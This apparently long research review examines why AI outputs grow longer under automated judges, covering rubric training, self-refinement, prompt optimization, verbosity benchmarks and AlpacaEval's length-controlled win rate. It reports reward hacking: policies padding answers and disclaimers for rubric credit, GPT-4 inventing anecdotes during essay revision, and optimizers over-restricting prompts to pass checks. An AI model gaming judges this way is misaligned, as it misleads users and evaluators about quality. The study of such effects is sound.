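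Answers may grow partly because rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics, and found that 90.2% of the weight was for things an answer should include. A typical criterion gives credit for stating that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Only 8.6% of the weight was for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail. Under such a rubric, an extra sentence can often earn credit and seldom lose any, so even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would reward the policy for longer answers.

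The policy improved on the criteria that carried most of the weight. The share of inclusion criteria it satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria it satisfied about things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared each prompt's answers at eight points in training. Answers that satisfied more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.53. For the criteria about things to avoid, the correlation was practically zero. They rightly warn that these correlations do not establish that the rubrics caused the growth. Length and satisfied criteria both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together will be correlated whatever the cause. A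 better test, which they suggest as a next step, would be to train the same model on rubrics with a different balance of the two kinds of criteria.

The longer answers also contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims overall. Answers that satisfied more inclusion criteria had more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of criteria satisfied. This matters for interpreting the fall in correctness because the panel's instructions tied that score to the number of errors, so a longer answer with the same error rate would score lower. The instructions also told the panel to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The judging without rubrics was therefore not neutral about length, and these instructions may account for some of the 78.4%.

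They can't account for all of it, because the same approach gave a much closer result on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by people. There the trained model's answers were 1.7 times as long as the original's, and the panel preferred the original on 407 of the 718 prompts with a clear winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder result to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to things an answer should avoid. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain why its answers grew less or why judges who didn't see the rubrics were less critical. The questions themselves may explain the difference.

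### Weak and strong training judges

Answers grew more when the training judge was weaker. The same pattern appeared in a second set of runs on science questions. The quality figures in this table are changes in GPT-5.4's overall rating, which it gave on the same seven-point scale without a rubric.

| Training judge and subject | Growth in length | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
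| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

In both subjects, the run with more growth lost more quality. Each row is a single training run, though, so chance may have affected the exact figures. The limit of 2,000 tokens per answer may also have reduced growth in the first row.

The weaker judge's mistakes help explain the extra growth. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that the whole panel refused. In about a third of them, the criterion had two parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. In another fifth, the judge gave credit for mentioning the right general topic without making the required claim. Both mistakes make it easy to earn points by mentioning many things briefly. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes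 in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

The simple model predicts that length will keep growing after quality stalls, but the evidence for this is mixed. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, quality stalled while the training judge's score kept climbing, as the policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. For the better judge, Mahmoud and colleagues report that answers to HealthBench questions kept getting longer after the score had levelled off, but only from 3,400 to 3,444 characters.

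### Revising an essay for a judge

Self-refinement also proceeds in rounds. The essay experiment in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* started with 23 college application essays by human writers. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 both judged and revised the essays over five rounds. Three human annotators then graded each version using the judge's rubric, and no annotator graded two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

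With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the judge was still too generous, but the human scores improved towards the end. People and GPT-3.5 agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving.

These scores do not show whether the essays got longer, but two sample essays show how revision can add text. In one, a student describes leading a choral speaking team. Feedback from GPT-3.5 as the judge repeatedly included requests for deeper reflection, and over five revisions the closing passage grew from four sentences to eight and lost its final joke. In the other, an essay about happiness, GPT-4 was both judge and author. After feedback requesting personal anecdotes, it made up a difficult semester at college, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. After a request for more personal examples, the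 next version included a friend called Lisa. Some other passages got shorter, so the samples don't show how much essays grew in general.

A fixed preference for length probably doesn't explain the inflated scores. In the GPT-3.5 runs, another judge, which was the same model but could not see the earlier rounds, gave scores that stayed close to the human ones. A preference for longer essays would have affected that judge too. The gap between judge and humans also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the author could see different numbers of earlier rounds. The shared history seems to have mattered more than the essays' length.

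*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a similar gap when a model trains on its own verdicts. Gemma 3 12B solved school mathematics problems and earned a reward when a judge based on the same model accepted its solution. In three of five runs, the judge accepted many more solutions after training, although accuracy hardly changed. In one of these runs, acceptance rose from 65.2% to 81.3% while accuracy fell from 24.2% to 23.4%. The gap did not appear when a different model first solved each problem without seeing Gemma's solution. These figures don't show whether the more convincing solutions were also longer.

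### Growth without a judge

Repeated revision can lengthen text even when no judge chooses between versions. In *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025), four models revised their own work over twelve turns. At each turn, the model saw only its previous version and a short instruction, such as to improve it. Told to make a scientific idea more novel, Llama 3.1 8B produced a final version more than 16 times as long as its first, but less than 9% of the final version's phrases were new. Claude Sonnet 4's final version was about four times as long as its first, and most of its phrases were still new.

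Programs also got longer with little change in meaning, and they often stopped working. With one instruction, Claude's first programs passed their tests 90% of the time, but within four turns the pass rates of the better models often fell close to zero. The experiment's design may explain some of this decline, because the original task was no longer in the models' input and they may have stopped following its requirements.

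In mathematics, longer answers were sometimes better. Llama's accuracy on difficult problems, averaged over the instructions, rose from 6.9% to 40.5% by the last turn, and the instruction to explain each step in more detail worked best. An optimizer that stopped all growth in length would have lost these gains. Javaji and colleagues used Gemini to compare the answers with known solutions, so the gains don't depend on a judge's general impression of quality.

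### A judge that can reject a revision

If a model tends to add text whenever it revises, a judge that can reject revisions might limit the growth. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for a method of producing training data. A model criticizes an answer, rewrites it, and compares the new version with the old one. If it prefers the new version, the cycle repeats, up to ten times; otherwise, the process stops. The same model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, can do all three jobs, and conciseness is one of its criteria.

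GPT-4 preferred answers revised with a judge's approval to answers revised without a judge in up to 72.5% of comparisons. When a judge had to approve each step, the fifth revision beat the second 81% of the time, compared with only 33% without a judge. The comparison between these two rates is somewhat unfair, because an answer reaches its fifth revision only if the judge has approved every earlier one, which excludes questions where revision had already failed.

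The evidence that the judge limits length is much weaker. Cayir and colleagues base the claim on one example, a request for a one-sentence description of summer, where the answer kept getting wordier without a judge. In a separate test, their method shortened answers by 52%, but GPT-4 had written the starting answers to be verbose. This shows that the method can remove obvious padding, but not what happens to an ordinary answer over several revisions.

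It's also unclear how much judgment the stopping rule involves. When Cayir and colleagues repeated the last comparison in each sequence, between the final accepted answer and the rejected revision, the judge chose each about half the time. A judge that accepts revisions at random would still end the process after one more accepted revision on average, so a fixed limit on the number of rounds might control length about as well.

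Language models gave all the preference verdicts in this work, so the results could reflect a bias the judges share. However, Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.5% on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate after training on the revised answers, compared with 34.8% after training on the originals. This suggests that the gain wasn't only due to length, as far as the length correction can be trusted.

### Excess text in deployed chatbots

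Chatbots often write far more than a simple question needs. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) measured this with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Some prompts are unclear, such as the number 42 alone, and the chatbot need only ask briefly what the user means. Others ask for a simple fact or a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient, and counted how many more characters a chatbot used. For example, if the minimal answer to a question about the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0", a 147-character reply has an excess of 146.

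They took the median excess for each of the three prompt types and averaged the medians. The results below cover the 76 models they tested and exclude hidden reasoning.

| Model | Average excess, characters | Unclear prompts | Simple facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
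| Gemini 3 Pro | 226.0 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

The oldest model in the table, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the least excess text of all 76 models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were nearly as brief when asked for a line of code, but wrote much more when the prompt was unclear. Choosing the minimal answers involves some judgment, and a user might welcome an extra sentence, but a thousand extra characters in reply to a simple question are harder to defend.

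YapBench can't show whether training against judges caused the excess. Borisov and colleagues consider training on preferences a likely influence, but they didn't compare models before and after it. Across 57 models tested at the end of 2025, newer ones tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation between release date and excess text was 0.21, which is weak enough to be chance. A later version could also be far less wordy than an earlier one. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 had the highest excess, while its successor GLM-4.7 had the fourth lowest, at 66.3 characters.

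## How prompts grow in automated prompt optimization

Prompt optimization can lengthen the prompt, the answers, or both. The prompt grows because the optimizer keeps adding instructions to fix mistakes. The answers grow if the judge gives longer answers higher scores and the prompt comes to include instructions to give more detail.

### One round of optimization

Suppose a company wants a prompt for summarizing customer complaints and starts with "Summarize this complaint." A typical optimizer that learns from criticism works in rounds:

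1. It runs the current prompt on a set of sample complaints.
2. A language model reads the summaries and criticizes them. It might point out that several left out the order number.
3. A language model rewrites the prompt in response, for example by adding "Always include the order number."
4. The program scores the summaries that the new prompt produces, either against known answers or with a judge.
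5. It keeps the prompts that score well and starts the next round from them.

Optimizers differ in how they collect criticism and which prompt they rewrite. The widely used TextGrad repeatedly revises a single prompt. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) describes an optimizer that keeps a pool of prompts instead. It runs two prompts drawn at random, and a model compares their outputs and explains what the worse one lacks. The optimizer then rewrites the prompt that produced the worse output and adds the new version to the pool.

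The optimizer in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026) runs the prompt on a whole training set and has a model diagnose each wrong answer. The optimizer then groups the diagnoses into recurring types of failure before rewriting the prompt.

### Why the prompt gets longer

Criticism points out mistakes, and the easiest way to fix a mistake is usually to add an instruction. An instruction that has become useless rarely causes mistakes, so it is unlikely to come up in the criticism. Deleting it rarely raises the score and might bring back an old mistake. If a 50-word prompt gains a 40-word instruction in each round and never loses one, it has 650 words after 15 rounds, 13 times its original length.

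Prompts can grow without length bias. In PrefPO, they grew even though the model that compares the outputs never reads the prompts and so can't favour longer ones. Singhal and colleagues measured the growth on 148 tasks that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing fewer than 300 words. Each optimizer ran for 15 rounds per task, with GPT-5 writing the criticism and the revisions. The lengths below are averages over all the prompts an optimizer produced, not only the final ones.

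| Optimizer | Prompt length, as a multiple of the original | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Prompts flagged for gaming the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 14.7 | 84.5% | 86% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 | 82.4% | 37% |
| PrefPO with minimal edits | 2.2 | 75.7% | 31% |

TextGrad's prompts were about three times as long as PrefPO's, but its pass rate was only two points higher, well within the margin of error of about six points. The minimal-edit version of PrefPO adds an instruction for the rewriting model to change as little as possible. Its prompts were less than half as long as standard PrefPO's, and its pass rate was 6.7 points lower, although the margins of error overlap here too.

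One task asked for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, ending with the line "Is there anything else I can help with?" TextGrad's prompt had 4,002 characters. It banned apostrophes and contractions from the whole poem and told the model to confirm that the final character had ASCII code 63, a question mark. PrefPO's prompt had 350 characters, and the minimal-edit version had 302. All three prompts passed every time.

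Many of the added instructions were stricter than the task required. A limit of 300 words became 200, and "at least 50" sentences became "exactly 65". Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking, because it makes the answer more likely to pass by restricting it unnecessarily. GPT-4.1 flagged prompts for this, but it also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, including one that only asked for an answer in English. The differences between optimizers are therefore more informative than the rates. Even the differences may partly reflect length, since a long prompt contains more instructions that GPT-4.1 could flag.

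Singhal and colleagues suggest that edits compound when an optimizer keeps revising the same prompt, whereas PrefPO spreads its edits over a pool of prompts. They didn't test this directly, but another of their results is consistent with it. When PrefPO always compared the two highest-rated prompts instead of a random pair, its prompts grew to 6.4 times the original length.

Prompts can also keep growing after they have stopped getting better. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tracked prompt length and accuracy on separate development questions for three tasks. On HotPotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several passages, accuracy improved most early on, then stayed fairly level while the prompt got longer. The pattern was much the same for a set of financial calculations. In mathematics, scores improved overall but fluctuated, and some later, longer prompts did worse than earlier, shorter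 ones. The researchers therefore select the prompt with the best development score, not the last one. This protects against harmful late revisions, but it doesn't remove useless instructions from the selected prompt.

The optimizer already had instructions to prefer revising, merging or deleting existing rules over adding broad new ones, but prompts still grew. Without a run that omitted these instructions, we can't tell how much growth they prevented.

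Some optimizers don't use criticism, and their prompts can stay short. EvoPrompt has a language model merge and rephrase existing prompts, and keeps the most accurate results. In *CAPO*, Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025) tested EvoPrompt on five tasks, mostly classification and mathematics. With Llama 3.3 70B, its best prompts averaged about 30 words, roughly the same length as the prompts it started from. This supports the idea that criticism drives the growth, but the comparison isn't controlled because the tasks differ from those in the PrefPO and Reflective Prompt Tuning experiments. Merging can also add text. Zehle and colleagues' own optimizer, also called CAPO, sometimes just joined two prompts when asked to merge them.

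### Prompts that ask for longer answers

The optimizer in *P3* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) could easily learn to request detail. It adds a short instruction to each user's question. For every training question, a language model proposes five instructions, the target model answers the question with each one, and a judge grades the answers from 1 to 10. The language model then proposes five more, using the earlier instructions and their grades as examples. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on the highest-graded instructions so that it could write one for any new question.

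The judge's prompt listed six qualities to consider, among them "depth" and "level of detail". Conciseness was not on the list.

P3 also optimizes the system prompt, the standing instructions that apply to every question. The initial version already asked for a "comprehensive, step-by-step solution". The optimized version kept that request and added that the response should deepen the user's understanding of the topic and be "engaging and informative".

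Zhang and colleagues compared P3 on AlpacaEval with two earlier optimizers, BPO and PAS. BPO rephrases the user's question, and PAS adds an instruction. Unlike P3, neither explores several candidates for each question. The figures below are averages over five models, including three versions of GPT.

| Optimizer | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| BPO | 38.1% | 41.3% |
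| PAS | 47.5% | 43.7% |
| P3 | 57.2% | 49.7% |

P3 raised the raw win rate by 23.1 points and the length-controlled rate by 10.1. PAS raised them by 13.5 and 4.1 points, and BPO by 4.0 and 1.7. Each optimizer's length-controlled gain was less than half its raw gain.

Zhang and colleagues don't report answer lengths, but the two win rates give a strong hint. Because the length-controlled rate assumes answers of equal length, a lower raw rate suggests that the model's answers were shorter than the baseline's, and a higher one suggests they were longer. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo started with a raw rate of 46.1% and a length-controlled rate of 55.0%. With P3, the rates were 70.5% and 58.3%. Its answers therefore seem to have gone from shorter than the baseline's to longer, and the gain shrinks from 24.4 points to 3.3 after the length correction.

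P3 raised the raw win rate of AlpacaEval's own baseline model from 50% to 69.9%. Hu and colleagues had raised it by almost exactly as much with a one-paragraph request for detailed answers, so much of what P3's search found for this model may amount to a request for more detail.

The optimized system prompt seems to have contributed to this. Without it, P3's average raw win rate was 48.7% instead of 57.2%, and its length-controlled rate was 45.1% instead of 49.7%. On Arena-Hard, another judge-scored benchmark, the average barely changed, at 56.9% without it and 57.1% with it. If the system prompt had improved answers in general, we would expect some improvement there too.

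But length is unlikely to explain all of P3's gains. The length-controlled win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model that may benefit from being told how to approach a question, rose from 19.3% to 35.4%. P3 also raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.9% to 84.8%. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search for those problems, in which the judge had the correct answers and graded mainly for correctness. A longer answer would have done little to raise the score unless it helped the model get the right result.

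To tell when the answers grew, and whether quality had stopped improving by then, researchers would need to record answer length and a separate measure of quality after each round of optimization. AlpacaEval scores from only before and after optimization can't show either.

### Penalties on prompt length

A long prompt costs money every time someone uses it, so some optimizers penalize prompt length. CAPO subtracts a penalty from the prompt's accuracy:

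score = accuracy − γ × (prompt length / length of the longest initial prompt)

Both lengths are in tokens, and the penalty weight γ is 0.05 by default, so a prompt as long as the longest initial one loses 5 percentage points. If the longest initial prompt has 200 tokens, a 300-token prompt with 80% accuracy scores 80 − 7.5 = 72.5 and ranks below a 100-token prompt with 76% accuracy, which scores 76 − 2.5 = 73.5.

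Zehle and colleagues tried five length-penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 on news classification and school mathematics. Accuracy stayed around 89% on the news task and between 73% and 75% in mathematics, and the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. With the larger weights, the average prompt length in the pool fell during the search and then levelled off. Shorter prompts use fewer tokens per evaluation, so the optimizer could run more rounds on the same budget.

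The penalty did not reliably shorten the best prompt, which is the one a developer would use. On the news task, the best prompts averaged 110 words with the default penalty and 128 without it. In mathematics, they averaged 481 words with the penalty and 297 without it. Each average comes from three runs, so chance may explain the mathematics result. The table that compares these versions seems to have its two length columns swapped, so the figures here follow the more detailed breakdown in the appendix.

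CAPO also adds worked examples to its prompts, and these made up 92% of the length of the best mathematics prompts. Without any examples, accuracy in mathematics fell from 73.7% to 59.2%. This 14.5-point loss is much larger than a typical length penalty, so prompts could score higher with some long examples than with none. Across all five tasks with Llama, CAPO's best prompts were more than six times as long as EvoPrompt's, but they were also more accurate (82.9% versus 74.6%).

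In *Promptomatix*, Murthy, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report a clearer trade-off between length and quality. They optimized 30 prompts for tasks such as classification, summarization and mathematics, using four penalty weights. They don't give a unit for length.

| Penalty weight | Prompt length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 11 | about 84.8 |
| 0 | 29 | 89.08 |
| 0.005 | 16.5 | 88.96 |
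| 0.01 | 16.5 | 88.96 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 84.83 |

A small penalty cut the length of the optimized prompts by 43% and lowered the score by only 0.12 points, so most of the text that the optimizer added without a penalty had very little effect on the score. The largest penalty left both length and score where they were before optimization. The optimizer seems to have made no useful changes at this setting, although Murthy and colleagues describe it as the most efficient.

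The formula they give doesn't explain these results. It adds a term for length to the prompt's performance:

objective = performance + λ × e^(−λ × length)

The second term shrinks as the prompt gets longer, so it works as a bonus for short prompts if the optimizer maximizes the total. With λ at 0.05, the bonus is 0.029 for a prompt of length 11 and 0.012 for one of length 29, which gives the shorter prompt an advantage of 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. But the longer prompt's score was 4.25 points higher, so it should have won. The software may put more weight on length than this formula does, and an appendix gives a version with a separate weight for the length term. Developers can't assume that a weight from one optimizer will work in another. A weight of 0.05 stopped Promptomatix from improving its prompts but had little effect on accuracy in CAPO.

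### Do shorter prompts give shorter answers?

A penalty on prompt length doesn't limit answer length, since an instruction as short as "Explain in detail" can produce very long answers. P3 prompted the model that proposed its instructions to keep them "short and concise", but the answers probably still grew.

The HotPotQA prompt from Reflective Prompt Tuning is an example of the reverse. It grew from a few lines to several hundred words, many of which tell the model to write less. If a passage gives a figure as "approximately 100", the model must answer only "100". If the question asks for a year and the passage gives a full date, the model must give only the year. It may justify its answer in at most three sentences. HotPotQA checks answers against short reference answers, so extra words could only hurt the score. In both cases, the prompt's instructions for answers match what the scoring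 method rewards, and the prompt's length is a poor guide to those instructions.

Zehle and colleagues acknowledge that CAPO ignores the length of the answers, even though this is another major cost that depends on the prompt. They quote 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Suppose an optimizer saves five tokens by deleting an instruction to answer in one sentence, and the answers become 100 tokens longer. Over a million calls, the shorter prompt saves $10 and the longer answers add $800. A penalty on prompt length counts only the saving, and a judge with a length bias might also give the longer answers a higher score.

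## The length-controlled win rate, step by step

The length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates how often AlpacaEval's judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's. The method fits a regression to the verdicts the judge has already given to estimate how the judge's preference varies with length. It then uses the regression to predict the win rate with the difference in length set to zero.

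A model can win because its answers are better, which Dubois and colleagues treat as a direct effect of the model on the verdict. It can also win because its answers are longer and the judge rewards length, which they treat as an indirect effect. The correction tries to remove only the indirect effect.

### The three terms of the regression

For each instruction, the regression predicts the probability P that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer to the baseline's:

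P = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability. It gives 50% when x is 0, more when x is positive and less when x is negative. The three terms in the brackets stand for the model, the length of its answer and the instruction.

The model term, θ (theta), is the evaluated model's overall strength relative to the baseline. If it were the only term, the formula would be the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses, with θ as the difference between the two models' ratings.

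In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. Dividing d by s puts the differences on a common scale. If s is 800 characters, the scaled difference is 1 for an answer 800 characters longer than the baseline's and −0.5 for an answer 400 characters shorter. The length coefficient, φ (phi), sets how strongly the prediction depends on length. It is positive if the model tends to do better on the instructions where its answers are relatively long.

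The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, flattens large differences. It turns 1 into 0.76, 2 into 0.96 and 3 into 0.995, and it never reaches 1. Dubois and colleagues included it because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns.

The instruction term accounts for the baseline doing better on some instructions than on others. The difficulty value γ (gamma) is high when an instruction is hard for the baseline. If the baseline were weak at coding, for example, coding instructions would have a high γ, and most models would win more often on them. The coefficient ψ (psi) measures how closely the evaluated model follows this pattern. The instruction term explains some of the variation between instructions, which makes the other effects easier to estimate, but it doesn't correct for a bias.

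### How the software fits it

Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty values, γ, first, because all models share them. They fitted one joint regression to the whole leaderboard, which then had more than 120 models, with ψ fixed at 1 for every model, and kept only the 805 values of γ. They then fitted each model separately, estimating its θ, φ and ψ from its own 805 comparisons. With 120 models, this means estimating 3 × 120 + 805 = 1,165 numbers from 96,600 comparisons.

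Separate fitting keeps the leaderboard stable. If the software refitted everything together, each new model would slightly change the difficulty values and so every earlier model's score. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that refitting would give better estimates of difficulty, but didn't think it was worth constantly updating the leaderboard.

The software also penalizes large coefficients to avoid overfitting, and it cross-validates the regression by repeatedly fitting it on four fifths of the data and checking it on the rest. A weak penalty on φ makes it harder for a developer to raise a model's score by cutting its bad answers short.

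The regression is fitted to the judge's probabilities and uses no human votes. It can therefore remove an effect of length from the verdicts, but if the judge prefers the worse of two equally long answers, the corrected score will contain the same mistake.

### A worked case

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.8. On one instruction its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, so the regression predicts

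logistic(−0.4 + 0.61) = logistic(0.21) = 55%

With the length term set to zero, the prediction becomes

logistic(−0.4) = 40%

So the judge is slightly more likely to prefer the model's answer as written, but the regression estimates that it would prefer the baseline's answer if the two were equally long.

With the same coefficients, tanh makes the effect of extra length level off. An answer two standard deviations longer than the baseline's has a predicted win rate of 59%, and one three standard deviations longer has 60%. The first standard deviation of extra length adds 15 points, the second adds 4, and the third adds less than 1. The correction can also raise a score. If the answer were one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, the uncorrected prediction would be 27%, but the length-controlled one would still be 40%.

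The length-controlled (LC) win rate is the average of these corrected predictions over all the instructions:

LC win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψ × γ)

If every instruction term were zero, the model in this example would have an LC win rate of 40%. If instead ψ were 1 and the benchmark had just two instructions, with difficulty values of 0.5 and −0.5, the corrected predictions would be 52% and 29%, and the LC win rate would be 41%.

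### Why the score is still a win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted the corrected score to keep two properties of the raw win rate. A model compared with itself should score 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline should turn a score of 40% into 60%.

The regression has both properties because θ and ψ are differences between the evaluated model's value and the baseline's. When a model's answers are compared with themselves, these differences and the difference in length are all zero, and logistic(0) is 50%. Swapping the model and the baseline reverses the sign of every term, and logistic(−x) = 1 − logistic(x). In the worked case, the baseline's predicted win rate would be 45% with the actual lengths and 60% with equal lengths, the complements of 55% and 40%.

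The regression can also predict the win rate between two models that the judge has never compared. If one has a model term of −0.4 and the other −1.0, and the instruction terms are zero, the first should beat the second with a probability of logistic(0.6), or 65%, at equal length. This assumes that a model's results against the baseline predict its results against other models well.

### Asking models to write more or less

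Gameability is how much a score changes when someone only tells a model to write more or less. Dubois and colleagues measured it by running six models three times: with no extra instruction, when asked to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, and when asked to give as much detail as possible. Win rates are in percent.

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, LC | Standard, raw | Standard, LC | Verbose, raw | Verbose, LC |
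|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Length control narrowed the baseline model's range the most in percentage points. Its raw win rate varied by 41.4 points and its LC win rate by 9.7. Mixtral's LC win rate hardly changed.

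Among the other four models, the range shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and from 15.2 to 12.1 for Claude 2.1. It grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca 7B, although their scores had also roughly doubled. Dubois and colleagues summarize gameability as a normalized standard deviation over the three prompts, which fell from about 26% to 10%. Asking for detail still raised the LC win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 30.2% to 33.8%, above Mistral Large's 32.7%.

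A good correction wouldn't necessarily make all three scores equal, because a model may leave out something useful when it tries to be concise or add something useful when it tries to be thorough. The test can't separate these real differences in quality from any leftover bias.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models that appeared on both. Dubois and colleagues knew of no automatic benchmark with a higher correlation at the time. The improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), with few models to compare and little room to improve on 0.94.

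It is still good evidence that the correction removed more error than it introduced. Arena's voters may like long answers too, so a correction for length could easily have made the agreement worse. But the figures are from early 2024, for models that are now obsolete, and they measure how well the score ranks different models. They don't measure how well it would work for choosing among many similar drafts from one model.

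The correction rearranged the leaderboard of March 2024 considerably. The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Samba-CoE-v0.2 | 1,469 | 21.8% | 27.6% | −1 |
| Samba-CoE-v0.2, best-of-16 | 1,578 | 27.0% | 31.5% | 0 |
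| Snorkel's Mistral, best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual's Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, mostly rose after the correction. Snorkel's version of Mistral, an open model trained with DPO, led Claude 3 Opus by 5.9 points on the raw win rate but trailed it by 10.4 on the corrected one. The largest falls were among open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with those models having exploited the judge's length bias. The exploitation may not have been deliberate, since preference training can lengthen answers even when developers aren't trying to score well on AlpacaEval.

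Between the two Samba entries, best-of-16 raised the raw win rate by 5.2 points and the length-controlled win rate by 3.9. By this estimate, length accounts for about a quarter of the raw gain, and the rest comes from other differences that affected the judge's choices.

### Two simpler corrections

Members of the AlpacaEval community had proposed two other ways to control for length, and Dubois and colleagues tested both.

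The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a number that grows with the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions for this number, and a logistic one worked best. The result doesn't behave like a win rate, though, because the two models' scores may not add up to 100%. For example, a model with long answers might win 70% of the time against a baseline with short ones. If the formula divides the model's 70% by 1.2 and the baseline's 30% by 0.8, the scores are 58.3% and 37.5%.

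The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter. If a model wins 60% of the time on 700 instructions with longer answers and 30% of the time on 105 with shorter ones, its raw win rate is 56.1% and its length-balanced win rate is 45%. Its weakness is that a small group counts as much as a large one. If only five answers were shorter than the baseline's, those five would determine half of the score.

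| Score | Correlation with Arena | Gameability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% |

The regression did best on both measures, but the simple normalization came surprisingly close. The three corrections differ in correlation by even less than the raw and length-controlled rates do, so correlation gives little reason to prefer one. Dubois and colleagues also chose the regression because it estimates a clearly defined quantity and its result can be read as a win rate.

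### When extra length is useful

The regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail. One model's answers about removing wine stains might be longer because they warn that the method ruins silk, and the judge might rightly prefer them for that warning. The length coefficient would then be positive, just as it would be for padding, and setting the length term to zero would remove credit the model deserved. Dubois and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the method assumes that users want to compare the two models as if their answers were equally long.

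Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the use. Someone choosing a model for short replies on a phone may want to know which one is better at a given length. But someone who wants a thorough medical explanation may care more about which answer is better as written, which the LC win rate doesn't measure.

In some tasks, controlling for length barely changes the win rate. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applied the same kind of regression to translations and found that the LC and raw win rates agreed within one or two points. The source text largely determines how long a translation should be, so there is probably little length difference to correct for.

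The length coefficient is also estimated from a pattern across instructions, which may be unrelated to the judge's preference for length. If a model writes longer answers to the questions it handles poorly, many of its long answers will lose. The regression will then estimate that length lowers the chance of winning, and the correction may raise the model's score if its answers are longer than the baseline's.

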